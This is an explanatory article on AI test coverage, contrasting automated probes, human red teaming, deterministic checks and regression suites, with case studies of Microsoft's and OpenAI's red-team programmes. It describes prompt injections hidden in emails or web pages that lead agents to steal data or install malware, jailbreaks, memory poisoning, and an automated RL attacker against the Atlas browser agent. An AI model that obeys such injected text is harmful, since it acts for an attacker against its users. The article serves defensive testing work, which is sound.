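# Combining automated probes, human red teaming and regression suites for AI systems without mistaking test volume for coverage

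## Probes, red teams, regression suites and what coverage means

Testing an AI system means giving it inputs and judging its outputs, in the hope of finding its failures before its users do. Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. These systems now answer questions, write code and, as "agents", operate other software. A chatbot may insult someone or reveal a private address, and an agent may pay a refund that nobody approved. A system's failure space is the set of all inputs and situations in which it would behave in a way its developer or users consider unacceptable, and nobody knows the full extent of that set for any system.

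Developers often report the size of a test campaign, such as the number of prompts or hours of expert attack, but this measures effort. Coverage is how much of a stated set of failures, techniques, situations or uses the campaign has examined. It can stay close to zero even after millions of tests, because ten thousand rewordings of one request examine little more than the first ten did. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners who had reused existing collections of harmful prompts often found them narrow. One described AdvBench, a widely used collection, as redundant, with many prompts that differed only superficially.

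The term "red team" comes from the US military, which used it by the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour; computer security adopted it later (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). For language models, two papers from 2022 set the pattern. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions, put them to a chatbot, and ran the replies through a classifier, a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive text. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers try to make AI assistants behave badly in open-ended conversations, and recorded 38,961 attacks. Both papers followed an earlier and smaller set of hostile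 conversations, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which also came from paid people and which Perez and colleagues used to train their classifier.

### Four kinds of test

Accounts of AI testing often discuss automated probes, human red teaming, deterministic checks and regression suites. These categories overlap because each name describes a different aspect of testing. "Probe" refers to how an input reaches the system, "red teaming" to who chooses the input, "deterministic check" to how the result is judged, and "regression suite" to when the test runs again. A single test can fit all four over time. For example, a tester finds a failure, then an engineer turns the conversation into a script, writes a rule that detects the bad outcome, and adds the test to those that run before each release.

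An automated probe is one test input, or a scripted exchange, that software sends to the system. It may come from a fixed test set, which stays the same whatever the system answers, or from automated red teaming, in which software, often another language model, generates attacks and revises them. Automated red teaming is therefore adaptive, meaning that each new attempt depends on how the system answered earlier ones. The judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure) is nearly always software too, because there are too many replies for people to read. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual options. A keyword list is easy to control but ignores meaning, a trained classifier copes with more variety but needs examples of the harm in question, and a language model takes little effort to set up as a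 judge. The choice of judge can distort any attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, judged to have succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the share of 50 requests with at least one counted success in 100 tries was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge.

Repeating a set of probes takes little besides computing time, so probes are well suited to measuring how often a failure happens. The result holds only for inputs like those in the set. Probes can also reveal unknown failures, but a model that generates them tends to repeat what works. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their question-writing model, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. More than 40% of its questions then succeeded, over ten times the original rate, but 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible".

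Human red teamers start with a system and a goal, try whatever they can think of to make the system fail, and choose each step based on what they have seen so far. The tester usually judges the result first and reviewers may judge it too, but agreement between them can be low. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Repeating a campaign is also expensive. Most of the crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so at that rate 38,961 conversations would cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in pay alone, and specialists in weapons or medicine cost far more than crowdworkers. A second campaign would also differ from the first, because the people would have different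 ideas.

Paying for human red teaming gives a chance of finding failures that nobody had listed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases in which the model unintentionally began to imitate the user's voice, a failure for which no benchmark existed. People also ask different kinds of questions from automated methods. In the comparison by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the questions from human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for any automated method.

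Human red teaming is a poor measure of how often a system fails. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them, paid by the task, filled in a template over and over. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and noticed that testers short of time kept returning to whichever risk area gave quick results, while harder areas might stay untouched. The success rate from such a campaign therefore depends as much on the testers and how they were paid as on the model.

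A deterministic check is a programmed rule that always gives the same verdict on the same output. Perez and colleagues mention a short Python function that detects whether a reply contains a social security number. For agents, the better checks often inspect what the agent did rather than what it wrote. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent says it has reserved a flight, and the check looks for the reservation in the database. Such a rule takes very little compute to rerun and shows whether a known failure has occurred. It misses anything its programmer left out, and it can give the wrong verdict even on what it was written to check. One Claude model scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research, partly because a rule that expected 96.124991… rejected the answer 96.12. The score rose to 95% after a researcher found the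 faults and Anthropic fixed them and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

Only the check's verdict is deterministic. The model's output usually involves chance, so its answer to the same question may pass the check today and fail it tomorrow.

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun on every new version to see whether anything that worked has broken. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of cases, drawn from core workflows and earlier failures, to run whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or the documents themselves change substantially. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* requires the team that owned an incident in live use to write a test for it, which then stays in the suite. A rule, a model or a person can judge the results, but the comparison is always with the previous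 version. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100%, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start for a new agent.

A failed regression test means a fault in ordinary software, but with a language model it may reflect chance or a real loss within an overall improvement. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares versions on "slices", groups of related cases on which the system used to perform consistently, because a single case is too noisy and a total score too coarse to show what broke. It also uses the slices to decide which tests to run first, since rerunning everything takes money and time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) makes reruns less expensive by recording an agent's run, including the model's answers, and playing it back. On six recorded failures, a full replay needed no model calls. Replay works for testing changes to the software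 around the model, but it provides no evidence about how a new model would answer.

A regression suite built from known failures tests whether those failures recur. A system can pass every test in it and still have any number of undiscovered failures.

Published figures do not always distinguish between these methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated approaches make red teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking, while a best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026) excludes all red-team testing, even the automated parts. A reader who sees "red-teamed with 50,000 prompts" should check whether a person or program adapted the prompts in response to the system's answers.

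### Why code coverage does not carry over

Software engineers have long used code coverage to tell how much of a program their tests have examined. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines it as the degree to which a test suite executes the program's source code. Suppose a payment program treats orders above $10,000 separately and every test order is for $50. A coverage tool will list the lines that never ran, so the engineer knows what to test next. This works because the program's distinct behaviours correspond roughly to distinct pieces of code, and the code has a finite number of lines.

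A language model has neither property in a useful form. Its code is a fairly short set of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and every input passes through much the same instructions. The difference between a polite answer and a dangerous one lies in the learned numbers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested earlier neural networks, including image recognisers and self-driving systems. In most of them, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that the obvious fix, counting neurons instead of lines of code, is of little help in revealing errors in language models.

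Counting inputs doesn't work either. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10<sup>80</sup> forms. Most are gibberish, but they are still possible inputs. Inputs also don't divide naturally into separate cases the way an `if` statement divides them in a program.

Code coverage can't detect a requirement that the program never implemented. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a booking system whose specification asks for bookings, cancellations, refunds and email notices. If the programmer or language model that wrote the program forgot refunds, tests of bookings and cancellations alone could execute all the code, and coverage would be 100%. Tambon and colleagues instead measure how many of the specification's requirements the tests cover. In their experiments, tests generated to cover requirements revealed 49%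 and 57% of the faults in two sets of programs, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to cover code. They studied programs written to a specification, which are much more clearly defined than a chatbot, but the lesson also applies to chatbots, because coverage is a fraction and someone has to define the denominator when the system doesn't supply a sensible one.

### Four meanings of coverage

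Coverage of an AI system is usually measured against a list of harms, a list of attack techniques, an inventory of the system's parts, or the mix of requests it receives in real use. A test campaign can score well on one of these and badly on the others, and readers can't tell from the word "coverage" alone which one is meant.

The most common list is of kinds of harm, such as hate speech, self-harm, privacy and fraud. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its coverage score as the number of threat categories, out of six, that the attacks activated. This score is coarse because one successful attack anywhere under "privacy" counts the whole category as covered.

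A list of techniques sorts attacks by method instead of by result. It includes jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to give help that it should refuse, and prompt injections, which place instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. Both families have subtypes. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, defines coverage as the fraction of listed techniques that succeed at least once against a given target, so an attacker who breaks many scenarios with a single technique scores low. Technique coverage in this sense counts only successes, so a thorough campaign against a system that resisted every attack would score zero. The report should give both this figure and the share of techniques attempted, so that developers can see how much of the list the testers tried.

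Coverage also depends on which parts of a system are tested. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the model from the system, which joins one or more models to data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. An agent may have a model, tools, a memory that persists between sessions and a user interface, and a failure can begin in any of them. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) presents a tool with separate scanners for the infrastructure, for the servers through which an agent reaches its tools, and for the model. The model scanner has some 7,000 harmful prompts from sixteen datasets, but adding more would not improve testing of the tool servers.

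Finally, the deployment distribution is the mix of requests and situations that a system meets in real use. Measuring coverage of it means weighting each kind of request by how often it occurs. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them concerns drug doses for children, and the system gets 1% of those wrong. The system then gives ten wrong answers a day to a kind of request that a random sample of 1,000 would most likely miss. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match real patterns of use, and recommends monitoring the live system as well. Real use is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, though, because an attacker picks the weak spot however rare it is in ordinary traffic. For attacks, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and how often they may try.

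### A grid of 1,600 cells

Suppose a developer lists 10 kinds of harm, 8 attack techniques, 5 parts of the system and 4 languages. Each combination of one item from every list is a cell, so there are 10 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 1,600 cells. The test team then reports that it has run 100,000 probes.

If those probes all fall in 40 cells, perhaps because the team bought a large set of English jailbreaks, they reach only 2.5% of the grid, and each of those cells receives 2,500 probes, far more than it needs. Running one probe per cell would reach the whole grid with 1,600 probes and could be done in an afternoon. But if a failure occurs on 1% of tries in some cell, a single probe has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance of missing it in *n* independent tries is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 5% at *n* = 300. Giving every cell 300 tries takes 480,000 probes.

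| Campaign | Probes | Share of cells reached | Chance of missing a 1% failure in a reached cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probes in 40 cells | 100,000 | 2.5% | below one in a billion |
| One probe per cell | 1,600 | 100% | 99% |
| Same total, spread evenly | 100,000 | 100% | about 53% |
| 300 probes per cell | 480,000 | 100% | about 5% |

Breadth (the share of cells reached) and depth (the number of tries in each) are therefore separate quantities, and the total number of probes does not determine either. Rarer failures also require many more tries. To have the same 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries, the developer needs about 3,000 tries per cell and 4.8 million in all. Statistical methods can estimate what remains unseen without that many tries, but they require their own assumptions.

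The arithmetic treats each try as an independent draw from the cell, but repeating one wording may not meet that assumption. If every wording of a request fails 1% of the time, sending one wording 300 times has about a 95% chance of finding a failure. If one wording in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen wording 300 times has only a 1% chance, and only trying different wordings improves it.

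Real models show some of both. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, put about 225 prompts to four models. With three tries each, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. With 20 to 100 tries, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and models with similar scores on the shorter test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 randomness settings and found that between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same verdict every time. In an exploratory breakdown for one model, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm were, so running the same 300 tries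 for every cell would be too many for some and too few for others. Both studies have a single author and use models that are small or no longer current, so the percentages should not be generalized, but the need to try each prompt more than once does not depend on them.

Testers who cannot test every cell sometimes aim to cover every pair of values instead. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes prompt injections by nine yes-or-no properties, which make 512 combinations, but checks only whether existing benchmarks test pairs of properties together. Even by this weaker standard, the benchmarks cover a limited part of the space, and a large benchmark can cover less than a small one with more varied scenarios. On the invented grid, 80 tests can include every pair of values at least once, with one test for each combination of harm and technique and the parts and languages rotated across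 the tests. Those 80 tests cover 100% of pairs but only 5% of cells.

A harder problem is that a grid contains only what its makers thought of. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers 20 topic tags for sorting attacks, and "Other" was among the common ones. Their models were trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attack that asked for a harmful program. Informal testing inside the company revealed a successful class of role-play attacks that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. The researchers called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". A grid can also omit languages. Purpura and colleagues cite the finding that GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages that had little training text and were not included in its safety training. In the invented grid, a fifth language would add 400 cells, or 120,000 probes at 300 tries each, but a developer who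 never thought of it would still report 100% coverage.

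## How Microsoft and OpenAI combine people with automated testing

To test a grid of harms and techniques, people have to think of the rows and software has to fill the cells. Microsoft and OpenAI both divide the work roughly this way, and both have published enough to trace a test from the choice of a target to a stored check that engineers can rerun.

### Microsoft starts from the harm

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, when the job was mostly to find ordinary security flaws and fool older machine-learning models. Between 2021 and October 2024 the team ran more than 80 operations (planned campaigns) covering more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each threat under five headings. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. Techniques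 are the actor's methods, which the team labels where possible with terms from MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods. The weakness is whatever lets the techniques work, and the impact is the harm that follows.

Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, and the technique is a prompt injection hidden in a message. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate their instructions from the material they read. The impact depends on the scammer's goal, which might be to steal data or install malicious software on the user's computer.

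In two of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues published, the testers played ordinary users with no harmful intent, one of them a person in distress talking to a chatbot. They argue that a harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker has worked to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Even a large collection of jailbreaks doesn't test how a system responds to a distressed user.

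The team chooses targets by starting with the impact and working backwards to how someone could cause it. The same model may help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and only the second use puts patients at risk. The team also narrows the list by considering what the model can do. Some attacks disguise a request in an encoding that only larger models can read, so trying them on a small model would waste effort. Dropping those cells from the grid is defensible because they contain no plausible failure, but the decision has to be revisited for each new model in case it can read the encoding.

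### What PyRIT automates

PyRIT is an open-source framework for automated red teaming that Microsoft released in February 2024. Microsoft (2024) described using automation to do the red team's routine tasks and to flag risky areas that people should examine more closely. PyRIT supplies collections of prompts, converters that change a prompt's form, attack strategies that revise an attempt after each reply, and scorers that evaluate the output. A tester states a goal and combines these parts as needed.

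A tester can easily generate a large number of tests by combining prompts, converters and repeats. Passing 200 prompts through 10 converters and sending each version 5 times produces 10,000 tests. Trying ten techniques on each request is useful, but the campaign still contains only 200 distinct requests.

Repeating a prompt is worthwhile when the aim is to measure a rate. In one operation, the team wrote prompts for an image generator that described people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. Software sent each prompt 50 times, and the team labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to distinguish a strong lean from an even split, but they can't reliably distinguish 50% from 60%.

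Bullwinkel and colleagues also rely on people to choose which risks matter and to design attacks that run through several parts of a system. People must define new harms too, because existing benchmarks measure only harms that someone has already defined. As models became more persuasive, for instance, the team examined whether one could run a telephone scam from end to end.

Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model works well as a judge of simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations, the team needed specialists to assess material that neither its members nor a model could evaluate. The team is also working with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts on guidelines for conversations with people in distress. These guidelines describe the scenario, examples of acceptable and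 risky replies, and the possible effect on the user.

Language is another gap in test coverage. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well, although the safety training had used only English. All four languages have plenty of written text, so the result is weak evidence about languages that have little. Translating the prompts would not be enough to test those languages, because what counts as harmful depends on the political and cultural setting.

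At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams build the fixes. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a tool for passing the red team's findings to product teams. It builds on PyRIT, a tool for security researchers probing finished systems, but is meant for engineers who are still building theirs. An engineer writes a finding as a test, connects it to the agent and runs it on every change. The test can check which tools the agent used and what side effects they had, and it can run many times, with the results compared to a threshold.

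Microsoft gives the example of a threshold that requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. With ten runs, an agent that acts unsafely 10% of the time would pass about 93% of the time, so an engineer would want a stricter threshold and more runs for a serious action. Microsoft also describes a finding encoded as a test as "permanently covered", but this is true only for the scenario in the test and any variants the engineer includes.

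### Why the team tests whole systems

Testing the model alone can overstate or understate a product's risk. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product because a filter blocks it, and the product may have flaws that no test of the model could find. In one operation, Microsoft's testers found that an AI application for processing video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

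Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes PyRIT as a tool for testing behaviour that passes through a model. It does not natively run agents or call their tools, and it does not check whether the surrounding system enforces its own limits. Engineers need checks like RAMPART's or manual testing to test permissions or tool servers.

Testing a model without its safeguards is still useful. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the team working on its image generator MAI-Image-1 first tested the model with no external safeguards and found that some hostile prompts produced harmful images. The team then turned on prompt and image filters, tested the combination on internal sets of hostile prompts and on a public benchmarking platform, and finished with a child safety review. After that review, the team made the filter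 more sensitive, accepting that it would block some harmless images. The tests without filters measured how much the filters would have to catch, and the later tests measured what got past them. Either result is sound if readers know whether the filters were on.

### The External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft already paid outsiders to test its systems before it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026. In the preceding year, it worked with ten firms that do general AI red teaming and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that the company expanded this work because finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team has.

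Through the alliance, Microsoft has made unconditional gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join red-team operations directly. A research group at New York University received $25,000 for its existing work on language models, as NYU (2026) reports. If the other gifts were of similar size, the total would be about $450,000.

The second part matters more for coverage. A laboratory that receives an unconditional gift has no duty to test any Microsoft product. This is good for its independence, but it means that the 18 laboratories are not 18 additional red teams. The specialists could add harms to Microsoft's list, particularly for languages and places that its own staff know little about. How many they add will depend on which operations Microsoft invites them to join, and the announcement describes a network that is still being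 built.

### OpenAI follows a finding from expert to evaluation

OpenAI has used outside testers since it prepared the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The white paper by Ahmad and colleagues describes the process. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives a recent example, the o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outside experts tested o1's resistance to jailbreaks, its handling of requests for help in planning real attacks, its use in the natural sciences, and broader matters such as its ability to do AI research. Scientists also examined how well the models developed protocols for biological experiments and handled laboratory safety.

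Both accounts only outline the o1 campaign, so an invented finding helps show how the steps fit together. A chemist asks o1 for a routine laboratory procedure, and the model gives a fluent answer that omits a step needed for safety.

OpenAI invites experts such as the chemist to match testing priorities that its internal teams usually set first. Staff begin with threat modelling, asking who might harm whom and how, and use early test results to see where a new model's abilities have grown. The outside experts then narrow or extend the priorities. For GPT-4 these included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while for DALL-E 3 they leaned towards misleading images and bias. A subject that the internal teams leave out gets tested only if an invited expert raises it.

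OpenAI may give testers an early version with no safeguards, one with some safeguards, one with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system, or the released product. Testing an early version reveals what the model can do, but the failures it finds may disappear before release. Even a late version may lack the monitoring and enforcement that protect the public product. Testers can see everything working together only in the released product, which users already have. If the chemist tested an early version of o1, someone has to repeat the test on the final version before drawing conclusions about it.

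OpenAI also chooses the testers' instructions and interface. Open-ended instructions suit a search for unknown risks, while a fixed list of subjects and threats makes results easier to compare. Testers may use a programming interface, the ordinary product or a special platform that displays several answers side by side. With five answers on screen, for example, a chemist can notice that only two of them omit a step.

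The chemist then records the conversation, the type of problem and its severity on a set scale. They also explain how they reached that rating, because the next person to read the record may not be a chemist.

Staff then decide whether the answer breaks a policy, which Ahmad and colleagues call a key challenge. The invented case is hard to judge because many content rules cover requests that a model should refuse, but the chemist's request was legitimate and the problem was the quality of the answer. If no rule applies, OpenAI must decide whether to write one or to change what it wants the model to do, and either choice changes the failure space.

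GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices went through the same step. The problem is related to fraud and impersonation, but OpenAI could also state the desired behaviour more simply, as a rule that the assistant should keep to its preset voices. A program can test that rule by comparing the voice in each output with the reference voice, and OpenAI built evaluations to detect deviations.

The last step turns the finding into tests that run without the expert. For DALL-E 3, outside testers had found gaps concerning misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write more like them. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model refused or sufficiently rewrote each forbidden request. This tested only the language model, so it would miss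 an unacceptable picture generated from an acceptable rewritten request.

An automated test based on the chemist's finding would have similar limits. A thousand generated prompts about laboratory procedures would measure how often o1 omits safety steps of the kind the chemist noticed, but they would all be based on one observation. The judge would also need to know enough chemistry to spot an omission. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because people need more knowledge to assess the risks in a more capable model's answers. They still recommend automated evaluations because expert campaigns take a lot of time and money, and a model may change soon after one ends.

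### A trained attacker for the Atlas browser

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types for the user. Any email, calendar invitation, shared document or web page the agent reads could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls the area exposed to such attacks "effectively unbounded", so no fixed test set could cover it all. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built to search this area.

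The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, as Perez and colleagues had trained their question-writing model. Before committing to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which simulates the browser agent's response and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and can repeat the process several times. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a harmful task may take many steps, and whether the attack has worked is often clear only at the end. The simulator's record gives the attacker more to learn from than whether the attack succeeded.

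When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. OpenAI can also use the records to improve safeguards outside the model, including monitoring and the model's standing instructions. Staff can feed in techniques they have seen real attackers use. By the time of the post, one such cycle had produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI had released to all Atlas users.

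The trained attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks tens or even hundreds of steps long. It also used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, which is good evidence for using automated attacks alongside human red teaming. The post contains no count of the strategies that people found and the attacker missed, so it doesn't show that the attacker could replace people.

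OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to reasoning that the company hides from users. Its failure to find an attack is therefore more reassuring than a failure by someone without that access, but an attack it does find might be much harder for an outsider to discover.

Once the agent has been trained to resist this attacker, its success against the same attacker is weak evidence that it will resist others, especially since trained attackers tend to repeat a few strategies. A fairer test would use people or software that had no part in the training. OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection for years and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

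### The voting test and the two interfaces

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections was about which part of a system the testers had used. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews.

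Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline or the day of the vote. The rates varied widely between chatbots. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

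Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. Developers use this interface to connect their own programs to a model, and they decide which features to add around it. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is plausible in principle, because a chatbot's answer about an election depends on more than the model. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* describes banners that Anthropic displays in addition to Claude's answers, pointing users to voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* sets out a plan to display information from the same nonprofit when people ask about voting. A tester who collects only the model's text through a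 developer interface may miss these features.

Web search matters more, since deadlines change after a model's training ends. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports a test of more than 600 midterm prompts (over 200 distinct prompts in three variations each), in which two Claude models searched the web on 92% and 95% of them. That measures whether the system looked for current information, while the nonprofit measured whether the final answer was right. A system can search and still rely on an outdated page or misread a current one, so both results can be true, and a high search rate cannot stand in for an error rate.

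If the web results were comparable, missing safeguards probably do not explain most of Claude's errors, and people using the ordinary product faced a similar risk. To settle this, testers would need to put the same questions to both interfaces in the same week and publish an error rate for each. They would also need a rule for scoring answers shown with banners. A wrong deadline beneath a link to the right one is still a wrong answer, but it may mislead fewer voters, and a judge that reads only the text cannot account for that.

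Ahmad and colleagues had described the trade-off two years earlier. A programming interface makes it easy to run many tests, but the consumer product is closest to how people will use the system. Tests run through the interface are therefore more likely to leave out part of the system.

### The two programmes against the OWASP manual

In October 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its guides to software security, released the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which offers an outside standard for comparing Microsoft's and OpenAI's published accounts. The manual divides a campaign into eight phases and applies them to models, applications, agents and interfaces that handle images or sound. Most of the two companies' published material is older than the manual, so the comparison shows where their accounts are detailed or thin but doesn't test compliance.

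| Phase | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Starts from possible harms and the product's use | Chooses subjects and experts after threat modelling |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the model's abilities and the services around it | Uses early internal evaluations of the new model |
| Attack surface mapping | Looks at whole systems; has a threat-modelling method for agents' tools and memory | Lists subjects to test; chooses which version and safeguards testers can reach |
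| Exploitation | Manual attacks, with PyRIT in support | Outside experts, automated methods and, for Atlas, a trained attacker |
| Persistence | Tests whether attackers can plant false information in a system's memory | Describes long attacks on Atlas, but none that outlast the task |
| Impact assessment | Chooses the harm first; has published severity levels | Tester rates the risk; staff decide whether it breaks a policy |
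| Reporting | Case studies and yearly totals | System cards, white papers and posts |
| Remediation | Product teams fix the problem and can keep a RAMPART test | Retraining, other safeguards and automated evaluations |

Impact assessment comes sixth in the manual, after the attack has succeeded, while Bullwinkel and colleagues choose the possible impact before they choose an attack. Starting from the impact keeps testers focused on failures that matter to users, but they may miss a harm that nobody predicted. OpenAI's open-ended instructions give testers more room to find such harms, but the results are harder to compare between campaigns.

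The persistence row has the least in it. In computer security, persistence means that an attacker keeps access to a system after the first success. This hardly matters for a chatbot that forgets each conversation, but an agent with a memory could carry a planted falsehood into later tasks. A test that ends with the first harmful action would miss this, however many times it ran.

The third phase is the most useful for measuring coverage because it maps the attack surface. Once a team has listed the inputs, tools, memories and permissions through which a system could fail, it can report what fraction of them it tested. Neither company has published such a list for a product showing which items it tested.

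### What each company publishes about coverage

In its transparency report, Microsoft counts more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures cover different periods and don't show how many of the reviewed features the red team also tested. The growth in operations is also hard to interpret. It implies roughly 67 operations in 2024, which would be most of the 80-odd that the team had counted since 2021. This is possible because work was expanding quickly, but Microsoft may also have changed what it counts as an operation.

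The product case studies describe their methods in detail but their results only vaguely. For the later image model MAI-Image-2, reviewers looked at more than 2,000 pictures and found only "a very small number" that were potentially harmful, but without the exact number readers can't estimate a rate. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, Microsoft ran its own evaluations of jailbreaks and prompt injection and reported "a higher degree of resistance", with no figure and no clear baseline. Even a figure would not have been enough to establish how resistant the agent is, because Microsoft's researchers have found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of language models as judges.

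OpenAI comes closer to publishing a denominator. Its white paper lists 16 areas of testing, from privacy and law to persuasion, with questions for each, but Ahmad and colleagues call the list illustrative and give no number of attempts for any area. They also suggest that a developer might disclose which versions a campaign tested and when, the categories, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced decisions. Those disclosures would show what kinds of testing took place, but not how many attempts each category received or how many found nothing.

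Some secrecy is justified. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a new jailbreak can help people misuse a model, and the same applies to the successful attacks on Atlas. The argument is much weaker for totals by category, which would show how testers spread their effort without explaining how any attack works. A company might still withhold the totals to avoid pointing attackers to neglected areas, but it could publish them after testing those areas.

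Outside testers only partly solve the problem. They can disagree with the company about what they found, and OpenAI values them because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. But in both programmes the company decides whom to invite and what access to give them, and it controls the complete record. Members of the public can test the released product, as the Dewey Square Group did with voting questions, but they cannot repeat the tests on earlier versions or learn which areas the invited experts did not test.

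## People and scripts on the same thirty security challenges

Microsoft and OpenAI mostly rely on people to find new kinds of failure and on software to repeat and vary the tests. One large set of evidence on whether software is also the better attacker comes from Crucible, a free website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges over 400 days, and concluded that automated approaches significantly outperform manual ones.

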